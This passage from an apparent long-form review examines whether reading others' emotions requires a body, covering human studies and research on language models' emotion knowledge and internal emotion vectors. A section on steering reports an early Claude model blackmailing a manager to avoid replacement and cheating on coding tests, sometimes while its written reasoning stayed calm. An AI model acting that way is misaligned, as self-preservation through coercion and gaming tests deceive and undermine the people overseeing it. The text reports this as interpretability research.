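| | | Moving muscles on instruction | 0.40 points happier |
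| | | Pen in teeth | 0.04 points happier |

Deliberately making a happy face therefore seems to make people feel slightly happier, whereas holding the pen has little or no effect. But people who know they are smiling can more easily guess the purpose of the experiment, so some may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted.

These results matter for the first premise too. In their 2014 paper, Barlassina and Newen pointed out that bodily changes during an emotion could just as well be its effects as its causes. They relied on two kinds of evidence to show that the body contributes to emotion: facial feedback experiments, including Strack's, and studies of people whose emotional experience was impaired by damage to the insula. The first kind is now weaker than it seemed in 2014. (The reviewer of Prinz's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews already thought that he had no compelling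 evidence for embodied appraisals.)

These experiments tested only one step, whether a person's own expression affects their feelings. None asked people to recognise anyone else's emotion. An effect of half a point after a deliberate smile doesn't show that a tiny, unnoticed copy of someone else's expression would give the friend a useful signal, especially for telling fear from surprise.

### Recognising expressions with a paralysed face

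People with Moebius syndrome provide a more direct test, because they are born with weak or paralysed facial muscles and many can't smile or frown. If people need to copy an expression to recognise it, those with the syndrome should have great difficulty recognising other people's expressions.

In *Facial mimicry is not necessary to recognize emotion*, Rives Bogart and Matsumoto (2010) tested 37 adults with Moebius syndrome, which causes facial paralysis, and 37 similar adults without it. The two groups did not differ reliably in how accurately they recognised facial expressions. Among the adults with the syndrome, those who could move their faces more did not tend to recognise more expressions.

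*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza, 2020) reports the results of more demanding tests on 11 people with Moebius syndrome. Some had difficulties, but others did as well as people without the condition. These people had never been able to make the expressions, so it is doubtful that their brains could simulate making them.

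However, in *Inability to move one's face dampens facial expression perception* (2023), Japee and colleagues tested how much expression people need to see before they can identify it. They report that people with Moebius syndrome were less efficient than others at reading emotion from faces but did well with bodies. This fits the idea that moving one's own face helps in learning to read other faces. Other explanations are possible, because the syndrome often affects eye movements as well, and people may respond differently to a child who doesn't smile back.

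One person who recognises expressions normally without ever having made them is enough to show that facial re-enactment isn't necessary. Facial movement could still help, which would be consistent with a lower average for the group. But everyone in these studies had a heart, lungs and a stomach, and had presumably felt afraid many times, so the results are evidence against the need for a moving face but leave open whether recognition requires a body at all.

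### Does brain activity predict who reads emotions well?

Re-enactment in the brain might not involve any visible movement. Researchers often look for it in the mu rhythm, electrical activity at 8 to 13 cycles a second over the brain areas that control movement and sense touch. The rhythm weakens when people move and when they watch someone else move, so a weaker rhythm while watching may mean they are simulating what they see.

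Genzer, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Mu rhythm suppression over sensorimotor regions is associated with greater empathic accuracy*, tested whether this activity predicts how well people follow a real speaker's feelings. They used recordings of people telling emotional stories from their own lives. Participants either saw and heard a speaker, watched a silent video or listened to the sound alone while the researchers recorded their brain activity. They then went through the same clips again and rated the speaker's feelings from moment to moment, as in Zaki's 2009 experiment.

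In the first experiment, with 20 American students, a weaker rhythm over the right side of the brain was associated with more accurate ratings (β = −0.21, 95% confidence interval −0.40 to −0.01). The left side showed no such link. Removing the sound had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy by 0.86 on the same standardised measure, while removing the picture made no significant difference.

In the second experiment, with 46 Israeli students, Genzer and colleagues analysed the rhythm in the same way, but its link with accuracy was no longer significant. They then ran an exploratory analysis using a narrower range of frequencies for each person. They found a link only for silent video, and that link fell just short of significance (β = −0.15, *p* = 0.053).

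The results also depended on how the researchers treated unusual scores. They kept these scores in the first experiment and removed them in the second. When they reversed this choice, the link was not significant in either experiment.

The moment-by-moment results are equally mixed. In the first experiment, a weaker mu rhythm predicted whether people would notice a change in the speaker's mood within a three-second window. In the second, the only significant predictor was activity at the back of the head. Researchers usually associate this activity with visual attention, so people who notice more mood changes may simply be watching more closely.

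The study is therefore weak evidence that re-enactment helps, and it can't show that re-enactment makes people more accurate, because the researchers measured brain activity without changing it. If the exploratory result is real, re-enactment helps most when people can see the speaker but can't hear the words, whereas a model reading a transcript has only the words.

### Working out the driver's fear from the lorry

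The main reply to the argument is that recognising an emotion can rest on knowledge of situations and appraisals, without any re-enactment. The driver's message mentions a lorry, her speed and the one-metre gap. Anyone who knows about roads can infer from these details that she was afraid, so the chatbot doesn't need to see her face.

People do use this kind of knowledge. Genzer and colleagues distinguish sharing another person's experience from reasoning about it, and cite evidence that the two involve different brain systems. Photographs of faces tend to engage areas linked with sharing, whereas written descriptions of what caused someone's feelings tend to engage areas linked with reasoning. If people rely mainly on reasoning when they read about emotion, a language model may not be missing much when it reads the driver's account.

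The models match or beat people on written tests and transcripts without any bodily reaction to the stories, which also supports the reply. This shows that a system can give accurate answers without a body, though the body may still help human readers. People also learn a good deal about experiences they can't have, as blind people do about sight.

A defender of the argument can answer that the model's knowledge comes from people with bodies, since somebody had to feel a pounding heart before anyone could write about it. This is true, but it doesn't show that the model can't use that knowledge. Relying on people's descriptions would be more of a limitation for sensations that people rarely put into words. Many people have described a pounding heart, but probably far fewer have described how the shaking after a near miss differs from the shaking before an exam.

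Damasio's patients could use their social knowledge in the laboratory, yet they repeatedly made bad personal decisions outside it. So someone who lacks emotional reactions can do well on written problems and still show poor judgement in real life. A chatbot that does well on multiple-choice tests might likewise give poor advice in a long, confusing conversation.

However, the patients mainly struggled with decisions about their own lives, and Damasio's explanation is that bad options no longer felt bad to them. Their choice of unsuitable friends might also involve misreading people, but they could equally have read the warning signs correctly and ignored them. Patients with brain damage have also lost part of a system that developed with that part in place. A language model never had that part, and its training may have led it to solve the same problems in another way.

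Re-enactment might still help when a person's feelings are unusual for the situation. Suppose the driver felt mostly exhilarated. Someone relying on general knowledge of near misses would expect fear, while a friend who saw her flushed face and heard her laugh might feel some of her excitement. But the friend could also have recognised the excitement from the laugh alone. And if the friend reacted to the story with terror, relying on that reaction would lead the friend to misjudge her feelings.

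Even if the chatbot predicted the driver's feelings perfectly, on James's account it would have what he called a "feelingless cognition" of her fear and would never know what fear is like. Some people will regard that as a gap in its understanding, and others will say it understands fear without having felt it. Test scores can't settle this disagreement, because a reader who has been terrified and one who hasn't can both correctly answer a question about the driver's feelings.

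Genzer and colleagues had no condition in which people read the stories, but adding one could show whether a reader's body contributes to accuracy. If a weaker mu rhythm also went with more accurate judgements of written accounts, re-enactment would look more relevant to language models. If the link appeared only with silent video, that would suggest that people re-enact mainly what they see, and that their bodies add little when the words already explain the feeling.

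## What can a model learn about voices, faces and bodies from reading alone?

A model trained only on text has never processed audio of a shaking voice, but its training data include many sentences about shaking voices. It can learn from these sentences when voices shake and what people usually take that to mean. It gets much less information about how often voices shake, or about cues that writers rarely mention.

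### How predicting words teaches emotional cues

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token in a text. It gives every possible token a probability, and training adjusts the model to make the token that came next more probable. The penalty for a prediction is −log₂ of that token's probability, the same formula used to measure the sarcasm programs' mistakes.

Suppose a novel describes a man speaking at his mother's funeral with the sentence "He got as far as his mother's name, and then his voice cracked". A model that has learned nothing about funerals might give "cracked" a probability of 1 in 1,000, for a penalty of about 10 bits. If it has learned that voices often crack when people talk about someone who has died, it might give the word a probability of 1 in 4, reducing the penalty to 2 bits. Learning the connection between grief and the voice improves the model's predictions,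 so training favours it even without explicit instruction.

A model learns to predict emotions from cues by the same process. After "His voice cracked, and she realised he was", its prediction is better if it gives "crying" a higher probability than "hungry".

A model can learn different connections between expression and emotion from different kinds of writing. A novelist can describe a clenched jaw and then reveal what the character is thinking, which a real observer seldom finds out. A film script may put "(voice breaking)" just above a line of dialogue, which links particular words to a way of saying them. A psychiatrist's notes might record that a patient diagnosed with depression spoke slowly and avoided eye contact. Research papers give acoustic details, such as the high, bright voice of hot anger.

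Even simple statistics about which words occur together contain some information about where people feel emotions in the body. In *Embodied language of emotions*, Giraud, Marelli and Nava (2023) phoned 126 Italians, 95 of them blind or visually impaired, and asked where in the body they felt each of 15 emotions. Using a program much simpler than a large language model, which represents words by the contexts in which they appear, they also measured how close each emotion word was to each body-part word. They then compared these measurements with people's answers.

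The word statistics matched sighted people's answers only loosely, with a correlation of 0.29. The blind and sighted groups' answers were much more alike, with correlations above 0.79. A modern language model could probably learn more from the same writing. Idioms such as "boiling with anger" may help, but idioms can also mislead, because someone who gets "cold feet" about a wedding doesn't necessarily feel anything in her feet.

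### Writers leave out what is ordinary

People tend to write down what they find notable and leave out what is ordinary or unnoticed, a tendency known as reporting bias. Hardly anyone writes that a colleague blinked at the usual rate or said good morning in her normal voice. A model that learns from text therefore learns how often people mention something, which can be very different from how often it happens.

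Written accounts can make an emotional cue seem much more common than it is. Suppose 1,000 people give a speech at a funeral and 100 of their voices crack. Writers mention 60 of the cracked voices and 18 of the 900 steady ones, perhaps because the steadiness surprised them. Of the 78 voices described, 60 crack, or 77%, compared with 10% of all the speakers' voices. A model that treated these accounts as representative might wrongly conclude that a man who spoke steadily wasn't very upset.

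The model would still be right that grief can make a voice crack, so it could do well on a test question about what a cracking voice at a funeral means. But it would misjudge how much to infer from the cue or its absence. Writers also rarely mention a voice that cracks because the speaker is thirsty or has a cold, so written accounts probably make the cue look more reliable than it is.

Faces in fiction probably have the same problem. In the meta-analysis that Barrett and colleagues cite, people made the predicted facial expression in only 22% of emotional episodes. Novelists have good reason to make angry characters scowl more often than that, so that readers know they are angry. A model may be able to quote the 22% figure from the meta-analysis, but novels with scowling characters greatly outnumber meta-analyses, so it may not apply the figure when it judges a particular person's emotions.

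Some cues are missing from text because people don't notice them or have no everyday word for them. A listener may get the impression that a friend is anxious from a slight change in timing and pitch, and later write only "she seemed anxious".

### Models rate feelings better than movements

If writing leaves out ordinary physical detail, models should know less about how things look and feel than about whether people like them. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,442 English words with people's ratings. "Grounding" means connecting a word or concept to perception and action, as well as to other words.

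The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. They covered 18 features of each word, which Xu and colleagues divided into three groups:

- Seven non-sensorimotor features include valence (how good or bad something is) and arousal (how exciting or calming it is).
- Six sensory features cover sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception, which is the sense of what is happening inside one's own body.
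- Five motor features measure how far people experience something by moving the mouth and throat, the rest of the head, the torso, the hands and arms, or the feet and legs.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini nearly the same written instructions as the human participants. They changed the wording to ask how far "human beings" experience words through sensation or movement, because a model kept generating replies that it had no body and couldn't experience words that way.

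They also checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Features | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The models' valence ratings closely matched people's average ratings, with correlations of 0.93 for GPT-4 and 0.90 for GPT-3.5. For arousal, the correlation was only 0.64 for both models, but two separate sets of human arousal ratings also had a correlation of only 0.62, so the lower result may have little to do with the models.

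These results show that models can learn from text how people feel about things, but "emotion" here has a narrow meaning. Knowing that "funeral" is an unpleasant word is much easier than knowing how a mourner's chest feels. Xu and colleagues classify such bodily sensations as interoception, a sensory feature. On interoception, GPT-4's agreement with people was nearly as high as people's agreement with each other, while the other three models fell far short.

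The weak motor results are relevant to non-verbal cues because people express emotion by moving the throat, face and body. However, a typical question was how much people experience "flower" through actions of the torso. A model could answer such questions poorly and still be good at explaining what a clenched jaw means, which the models were not asked to do.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the motor results, but their data can't show which is right. Writers may describe movements less often, which would be a form of reporting bias, or motor concepts may depend more on having a body.

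### Do pictures or more ratings close the gap?

GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, whereas GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. Xu and colleagues found that the models trained on images improved most on features related to vision. How closely a feature was related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM.

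This fits the idea that pictures supply some of what writing omits, but the models in each pair differed in many other ways too. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed comparably to GPT-4. If that similarity extends to the visual features, training on pictures can't be the only way to improve on them.

Visual training doesn't guarantee good visual ratings either. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, which accepts images. Its ratings of how much people experience what a word refers to through sight had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, no better than guessing.

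The researchers then trained the model further on people's sensory and motor ratings of other words. They measured how closely the model and people agreed on which of 1,572 test words had similar ratings. This agreement rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Much of the improvement carried over to Dutch words, although the further training was in English.

The extra training used only words and numbers, which suggests that text can convey much more about physical experience than ordinary writing does, provided that people record that experience systematically. But the model may also have learned how to use the rating scale. A version trained on questions and answers improved much less when Wu and colleagues asked it for ratings, so the gains seem quite specific to the training task.

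### What models mention without a prompt

A rating task specifies which feature to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) also tested what models produce without that guidance. They gave 21 models abstract words and asked for properties, situations or associations that came to mind. For "art", a person might list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

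In one experiment, each model gave four answers for each of 293 words. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: sensation and movement, emotion and internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. They then checked whether models and people used each category for the same words.

The best model had an average correlation of 0.37 with people, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. A second experiment, with different words and categories, gave similar results, 0.33 and 0.91. The study included models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but newer and larger models weren't reliably closer to people.

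Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave many more verbal associations than people did and mentioned emotions and internal states much less. The other models showed the same pattern.

Chlapanis and colleagues asked models to rate 751 nouns on 14 features, including emotion, sound and movement. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. Models seem to have learned a good deal about these features but don't mention them the way people do.

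The gap between 0.37 and the ceiling of 0.97 would be smaller if the comparison were with one person, because the ceiling comes from group averages. But random variation can't be the main explanation, because the models' answers were more similar to one another than to people's, which suggests that different models share tendencies that people don't have.

One possible reason is that language models learn from finished writing. An essay about justice may mention courts and fairness many times without describing the anger that made its author write it. Another is that developers train chatbots to give informative answers, and "fairness" may seem more informative than "the time my brother got the bigger room". The experiments don't separate these explanations.

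### Which words does a speaker emphasise?

Emphasis is a non-verbal cue that models can partly predict from text. The meaning of "I never said you were upset" depends on whether the speaker stresses "I" or "upset". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, tested how well models can work out the emphasis in audiobooks.

An automatic procedure had assigned each word one of three levels of emphasis, based on its pitch, loudness and duration in the recording. The researchers then compared programs given the text with programs given the sound.

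| Method | Input | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the word's most common level | Word alone | 62.0% |
| Ask Qwen3.8 27B, with 500 examples | Text | 62.0% |
| Probe Qwen3.8 27B's hidden states | Text | 66.7% |
| Best text model, trained further on the task | Text | 68.8% |
| Best speech model | Recording | 84.7% |
| Repeat the labelling procedure | Recording | 91.4% |

The best text model was less than seven points better at predicting emphasis than a list of each word's usual emphasis. Larger models did little better than small ones. Giving models up to three preceding sentences changed their accuracy by at most 0.1 points, though long stories can help a reader infer someone's general mood.

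The probe did better than the model's own answers, so the hidden states contained information that was missing from those answers. Part of a probe's success can come from its own training, so the researchers trained a second probe on the model's representation of each word before the model had processed the context. The second probe scored 62.9%, compared with 66.7% for the first, which is evidence that the model had extracted something about emphasis from the sentence.

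When the researchers asked models directly, the models seemed to rely on a rule of thumb. The main stress in an English sentence often comes near the end, and a model could easily have read that rule. But GPT-4o applied it far too often, giving the last word the highest level of emphasis 81% of the time, compared with 32% for the actual readers.

The clearest evidence that some emphasis has to be heard comes from texts that two people read aloud. On 143 recordings, the best speech model matched the reader it heard on 80% of the words and the other reader on 66%. The text models had no way to tell the readers apart. The best text model matched one reader on 67% of the words and the other on 71%, though the readers matched each other on only 64%. It seems to have predicted the emphasis the two readings shared, but not the choices particular to each reader.

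The speech models had an advantage because the procedure calculated the correct answers from the recordings. Emphasis is also only one part of prosody, and an audiobook reader can stress a word without feeling anything. Even so, the result shows that text-trained models may predict a typical delivery quite well and still get a particular speaker wrong.

### Blind people's knowledge of sight

Studies of blind people also test how much someone can learn about a sense without having it. In 1951 Cutsforth argued that blind children used visual words with no sensory basis, and that this made their thinking vague. Critics of language models similarly say that models use words without knowing what they refer to. Later studies weakened Cutsforth's claim, according to *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects*. In one of these studies, blind and sighted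 children did not differ on a word association test.

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that people born blind acquire conceptual knowledge that strongly resembles sighted people's, including knowledge of things usually learned about by sight. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* also reports that verbs such as "sparkle" produced similar responses in blind and sighted people in a brain area sensitive to verb meanings.

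*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind and sighted people shared much of their knowledge but differed in fine details, especially about animals. A blind person can learn from conversation that a flamingo is pink and stands on one leg, but may never hear anyone describe the exact curve of its neck.

Language may also influence how blind people think about emotion. In the Italian study, the word statistics correlated somewhat more strongly with the answers of people born blind (0.38) than with those of sighted people (0.29). Giraud and colleagues suggest that language partly makes up for missing visual information. This is plausible, but the difference is small, and two analyses gave conflicting results on whether it also held for people who had lost their sight later or could still see a little.

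### Blind people's facial expressions

Facial expressions are a more direct comparison, but the evidence is easy to misread. *The role of visual experience in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Valente, Theurel and Gentaz, 2017) reviewed 21 studies of blind people, 17 of which provided evidence that blind and sighted people spontaneously make the same pattern of expressions. Blind babies smile at their parents' voices from about four weeks old, so they don't learn this from descriptions. Barrett disagrees with the general conclusion. In *Emotional "expressions" in congenitally blind individuals*, she considers whether people born blind make the standard expressions and writes that the answer "appears to be no".

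The eight studies of posed expressions are more relevant, because posing a face involves knowing what it should look like. Blind people generally found posing difficult. In one study, judges recognised 15% of the fear faces posed by blind people, compared with 38% of those posed by sighted people.

In another study, 20 blind and 20 sighted children understood the causes of basic emotions equally well, but adults found the blind children's posed faces harder to interpret. A child can apparently understand what makes people afraid without being able to pose a fearful face that others recognize.

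The blind children may still have known what the expressions involve. They may have known, for example, that frightened people open their eyes wide, but had less control over how their own faces looked because they couldn't practise in a mirror as sighted children can. Unfamiliar head and eye movements may also have confused the sighted judges.

Pamela Cole, who gave children the disappointing presents, ran a similar experiment with 12 blind and 12 sighted children. Both groups could cover their disappointment with a smile. When an interviewer asked how the other person might have known their feelings, seven of the sighted children mentioned controlling their faces, but only one blind child did. The blind children were more likely to talk about what they had said, as in "I didn't tell her". The reverse is true of a text-trained model, which can mention facial cues but has no face to control.

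### Where the comparison with blind people fails

A model trained only on text has no senses, unlike blind people, who can still hear voices, touch other people and feel their own hearts pound. When Giraud and colleagues asked blind people where in their bodies they felt fear, the participants could answer from experience.

People can learn a great deal from hearing alone. In *Social Understanding beyond the Familiar*, Landmann, Krahmer and Böckler (2023) played short spoken stories, narrated by visually impaired or sighted characters, to 29 visually impaired and 27 sighted people. Participants did not show more empathy, or a better understanding of the narrator's thoughts, when the narrator's sight matched their own. This is good evidence that people can understand someone whose experience of the world differs from theirs. But both groups heard the actors' tone of voice and had their own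 emotions to draw on.

Blind people's bodies may affect how they remember visual language. In *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, Dutriaux and Bottini (2025) asked people to memorise phrases such as "to see a guitar" with their hands either at rest or behind their backs. Hand position affected memory for these phrases only in blind people. They may connect "seeing" an object with touching it, which a text-trained model can't do.

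Blind children also learn language in conversation. A child who hears her father go quiet can ask whether he is cross and get an answer about that particular silence. A model in training mostly receives finished text, although far more of it than anyone could read in a lifetime. We can therefore learn from blind people that language can make up for much of one missing sense when the others work, but not how well it would replace all of them at once.

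### Knowing that voices crack and noticing that one has

Suppose a man rings his bank and says, "I need to close my wife's account. She died in March." His voice cracks on the word "wife's". A language model that reads only the transcript can infer that he is probably grieving. If asked, it can also explain what a cracking voice would mean in this situation, but it can't tell that his voice cracked.

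The transcript would be the same for a man who spoke calmly because he had done most of his grieving during his wife's long illness. More reading could improve the model's estimate of what widowers generally feel, but it wouldn't help the model tell these two men apart.

Noticing a crack in a man's voice also takes skills that reading about it doesn't. A listener has to distinguish the crack from a cough or a bad phone line, and judge whether his voice often sounds like that. A novelist who writes "his voice cracked" has already made those judgments for the reader.

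The model can use what it knows about these cues if someone else notices them and describes them in text. If a bank employee types "his voice cracked when he mentioned his wife" about a caller, the model may suggest offering condolences before asking for the death certificate. This response to his grief depends on the employee hearing the crack and thinking it was worth writing down.

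## What have studies of emotion inside language models measured?

When the bank employee types "his voice cracked when he mentioned his wife", the model's reply shows only part of what the model computed from that sentence. Researchers can learn more by examining its hidden states, as Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They built an emotion vector for each of 171 emotion words and found that adding some of these vectors to the hidden states changed which tasks Claude preferred and how often it cheated.

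Three other studies used smaller models whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. They examined the appraisals behind an emotion, passages that contain no emotion words, and models of different sizes.

### 171 emotion words and 205,200 stories

Sofroniew and colleagues listed emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "droopy" and "valiant", and wrote 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a chef who gets a harsh review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for every combination of emotion and topic, 205,200 in all.

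The stories covered the same topics for every emotion because, if only the sad ones had been about funerals, the researchers might have found a direction for funerals and mistaken it for sadness.

Claude's instructions were to convey the emotion through actions, physical sensations, body language, dialogue, tone of voice, thoughts and the situation, without ever using the emotion word or its direct synonyms. In one "nervous" story, a player waits outside the coach's office with sweaty palms and then answers in "barely a whisper". The ban covered only the story's assigned emotion, so other emotion words appear, as in a "desperate" story where a man sees fear flash across a woman's face.

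The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that they conveyed the intended emotion. Each story's reference label is still the emotion Claude was told to write about, much as the label for an actor's performance can be the emotion the director asked for. The vectors therefore reflect how Claude portrays nervousness, which may differ from how nervous people behave.

### How the stories become vectors

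The researchers ran the stories back through Claude and recorded the hidden states. They then calculated each vector in four steps:

1. For each story, they averaged the hidden states from the 50th token onwards, because the first few words may not yet show the emotion.
2. They averaged the results over all the stories for one emotion. Call this average *m*.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, *a*, which gives *v = m − a*. This removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction by Claude.
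4. They removed patterns that also occur in text without emotion.

For the last step, Claude wrote dialogues in which a person asks an AI for information and neither shows any feeling. The instructions ruled out even "Great question!". The researchers used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which data vary most, on the hidden states for these dialogues. They took enough directions *u*₁, *u*₂, … to account for half the variation and removed them from the emotion vector:

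*v′ = v − Σ (v · uᵢ) uᵢ*.

A direction in the "sad" vector probably has little to do with sadness if it also accounts for much of the difference among requests for spreadsheet formulas. Removing such directions reduced noise, but the main findings were the same without this step.

The researchers also use an emotion vector as a probe. They calculate how far a new hidden state points in the vector's direction, and call the vector active when this value is high. Unless they say otherwise, their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

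As a first check, the researchers scored a large collection of other documents against each emotion vector, and the highest-scoring passages illustrated the right emotions. They also calculated which tokens each vector makes more likely. These included "grief", "tears" and "lonely" for the "sad" vector, and "urgent" and "bankrupt" for the "desperate" vector.

### Twelve messages and a changed dose

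To test whether the vectors respond to more than words like "tears", the researchers wrote Claude twelve messages that each suggested an emotion without naming it. In one, the sender's dog has died after fourteen years, and in another, the sender hears someone breaking in while her phone is running out of battery. The vector for the intended emotion generally responded strongly.

Some of the messages contain emotional language. The one meant to suggest "loving" comes from someone who feels "grateful" to wake up beside a spouse of 30 years, and the one for "angry" ends with "I want to scream". The researchers also took their measurements at the last marker before Claude's reply begins, so the scores may partly reflect the reply Claude is about to write. All twelve messages activated the "loving" vector, including the one about the burglar, probably because Claude tends to answer people in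 trouble with sympathy.

Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a second test, in which only the number of milligrams changed in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. These shifts must have depended on what Claude had learned about safe doses, rather than simply on emotional words in the message.

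In another version, the sender feels great, has no more pain and wants more Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active at a dose of 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000. The difference was hardly visible in the early layers and grew in later ones as the model combined the number with the rest of the message. The sender is cheerful at both doses, so the vector must have been responding to the danger, not to how the sender felt.

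### Pleasant or unpleasant, calm or excited

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence and arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the 171 vectors to test whether they have a similar arrangement.

The first component accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene, reflective emotions from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that people had also rated in an earlier study, the first component had a correlation of 0.81 with the valence ratings, and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with the arousal ratings.

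Vectors for similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety or sadness and grief, also pointed in similar directions. The researchers consider none of this very surprising, because a much simpler program that represents words as lists of numbers might show the same structure. They present it as a check that the vectors make sense.

### Steering what Claude prefers

All of those results are correlational. To test whether the vectors affect what Claude does, the researchers first measured Claude's preferences among 64 activities. They asked it to choose between every pair of activities, in both orders, which took 4,032 questions. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

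The researchers then measured how active each emotion vector was while Claude read about each activity. Activities with higher Elo scores tended to activate the "blissful" vector more strongly (a correlation of 0.71) and the "hostile" vector less strongly (−0.74).

Finally, the researchers added one vector at a time to the hidden states for half of the activities and repeated all the comparisons. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if two activities have equal scores and one then gains 212 points, Claude would choose that one about 77% of the time.

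They did this with 35 vectors. The better a vector's activity had predicted high Elo scores in the first experiment, the more it raised the scores when added, with a correlation of 0.85. This correlation is between the results of the two experiments across the 35 vectors, so it doesn't mean that emotion vectors explain 85% of Claude's preferences.

The steering results are good evidence that the vectors influence Claude's choices. But Claude was choosing the activity it would rather do, which is a different task from working out how someone else feels.

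### Desperation and cheating

Steering also changed more serious behaviour. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as a company's e-mail assistant. It learned that the company was about to replace it and that the manager responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" instead lowered it to zero.

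In another test, the researchers gave Claude programming tasks with tests it couldn't pass without cheating. When they raised the "desperate" vector from strongly negative to strongly positive, its rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%.

In some runs with added desperation, Claude cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed. Anthropic says emotion vectors can therefore shape behaviour without leaving an explicit trace in the output. Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating, but then the text was full of capital letters and outbursts.

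### The vectors follow the words being written

Claude's emotion vectors follow what Sofroniew and colleagues call the "operative" emotion, the one most relevant to the words Claude is processing or is about to write. If Claude writes a story, the vectors reflect a character's emotions during that character's scenes and may return to Claude's own role when the story ends. In contrast, a person who has just had terrible news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

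Claude seems to switch from the emotion in a user's message to the emotion its reply needs. The researchers showed this with eight messages that call for a reply in a different tone. In one, the user has put all his retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's text correlated at only 0.11 with their activity just before Claude's reply. The second measurement also predicted the reply better, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.59 for the first.

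Claude can still take earlier emotion into account, because attention lets a language model use information from earlier tokens. In one pair of messages, a user says that things in his marriage have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately. Both versions end with the same sentence about a big anniversary party, but the "happy" vector was considerably more active in the "really good" version just before Claude's reply.

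The same mechanism lets Claude track which person has which emotion. When a text says that one friend is anxious and another is calm, and later refers to one of them as "her", the vector for that friend's emotion becomes active again in the later layers.

In dialogues, Claude also represents the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's along almost unrelated directions. These directions were nearly the same whether the speaker was the user, the AI assistant, or someone labelled only "Person 1". So a vector that is active during Claude's turn isn't reserved for Claude's own feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues take no position on whether Claude feels anything.

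### Emotion that a character doesn't show

The researchers also looked for a probe that would detect a character's lasting emotion even when it wasn't affecting the current words. They created dialogues that open with a description of how a character feels. The character then shows the emotion, hides it, or talks about something else. A classifier used the hidden states for the character's lines to choose among 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

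| What the character does | Classifier correct |
|---|---|
| Shows the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides it | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

The researchers concluded that the hidden-emotion classifier had probably learned quirks of their dialogues and not a general sign of hidden feeling, because when they tried it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content. Each scenario also began by describing the character's emotion, so the high scores on the dialogues don't show that Claude could have inferred it from the character's lines alone.

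The researchers suspect that if Claude keeps a lasting record of a character's emotion, it either stores it in a form that a simple probe misses or retrieves the emotion through attention only when needed.

The same investigation produced another kind of vector, for what the researchers call "emotion deflection". It corresponds to scenes in which a character doesn't express the emotion that the situation would normally provoke, such as staying outwardly calm when most people would be angry. Text can describe both the situation and the character's response. For example, the FACET item about the junior colleague includes both the senior employee's insult and the restrained reply.

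### Changing who was responsible

Claude wrote nearly all the material for its own vectors. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) instead used crowd-enVENT, a collection of 6,800 short, human-written descriptions of events. Each description has a self-reported emotion, from a list of 13, and ratings on 23 appraisals, such as how pleasant the event was, how sudden it was, and who was responsible for it.

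Tak and colleagues gave the descriptions to ten models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families, with between about 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model had to name the emotion as its next word. The researchers then analysed only the descriptions for which the model's answer matched the human label, of which there were at least 2,700. Their results therefore show how models arrive at matching answers, but provide little evidence about what goes wrong in the other cases.

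Probes detected the emotion increasingly well up to the middle layers, then improved little. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, the improvement levelled off at about layer 10.

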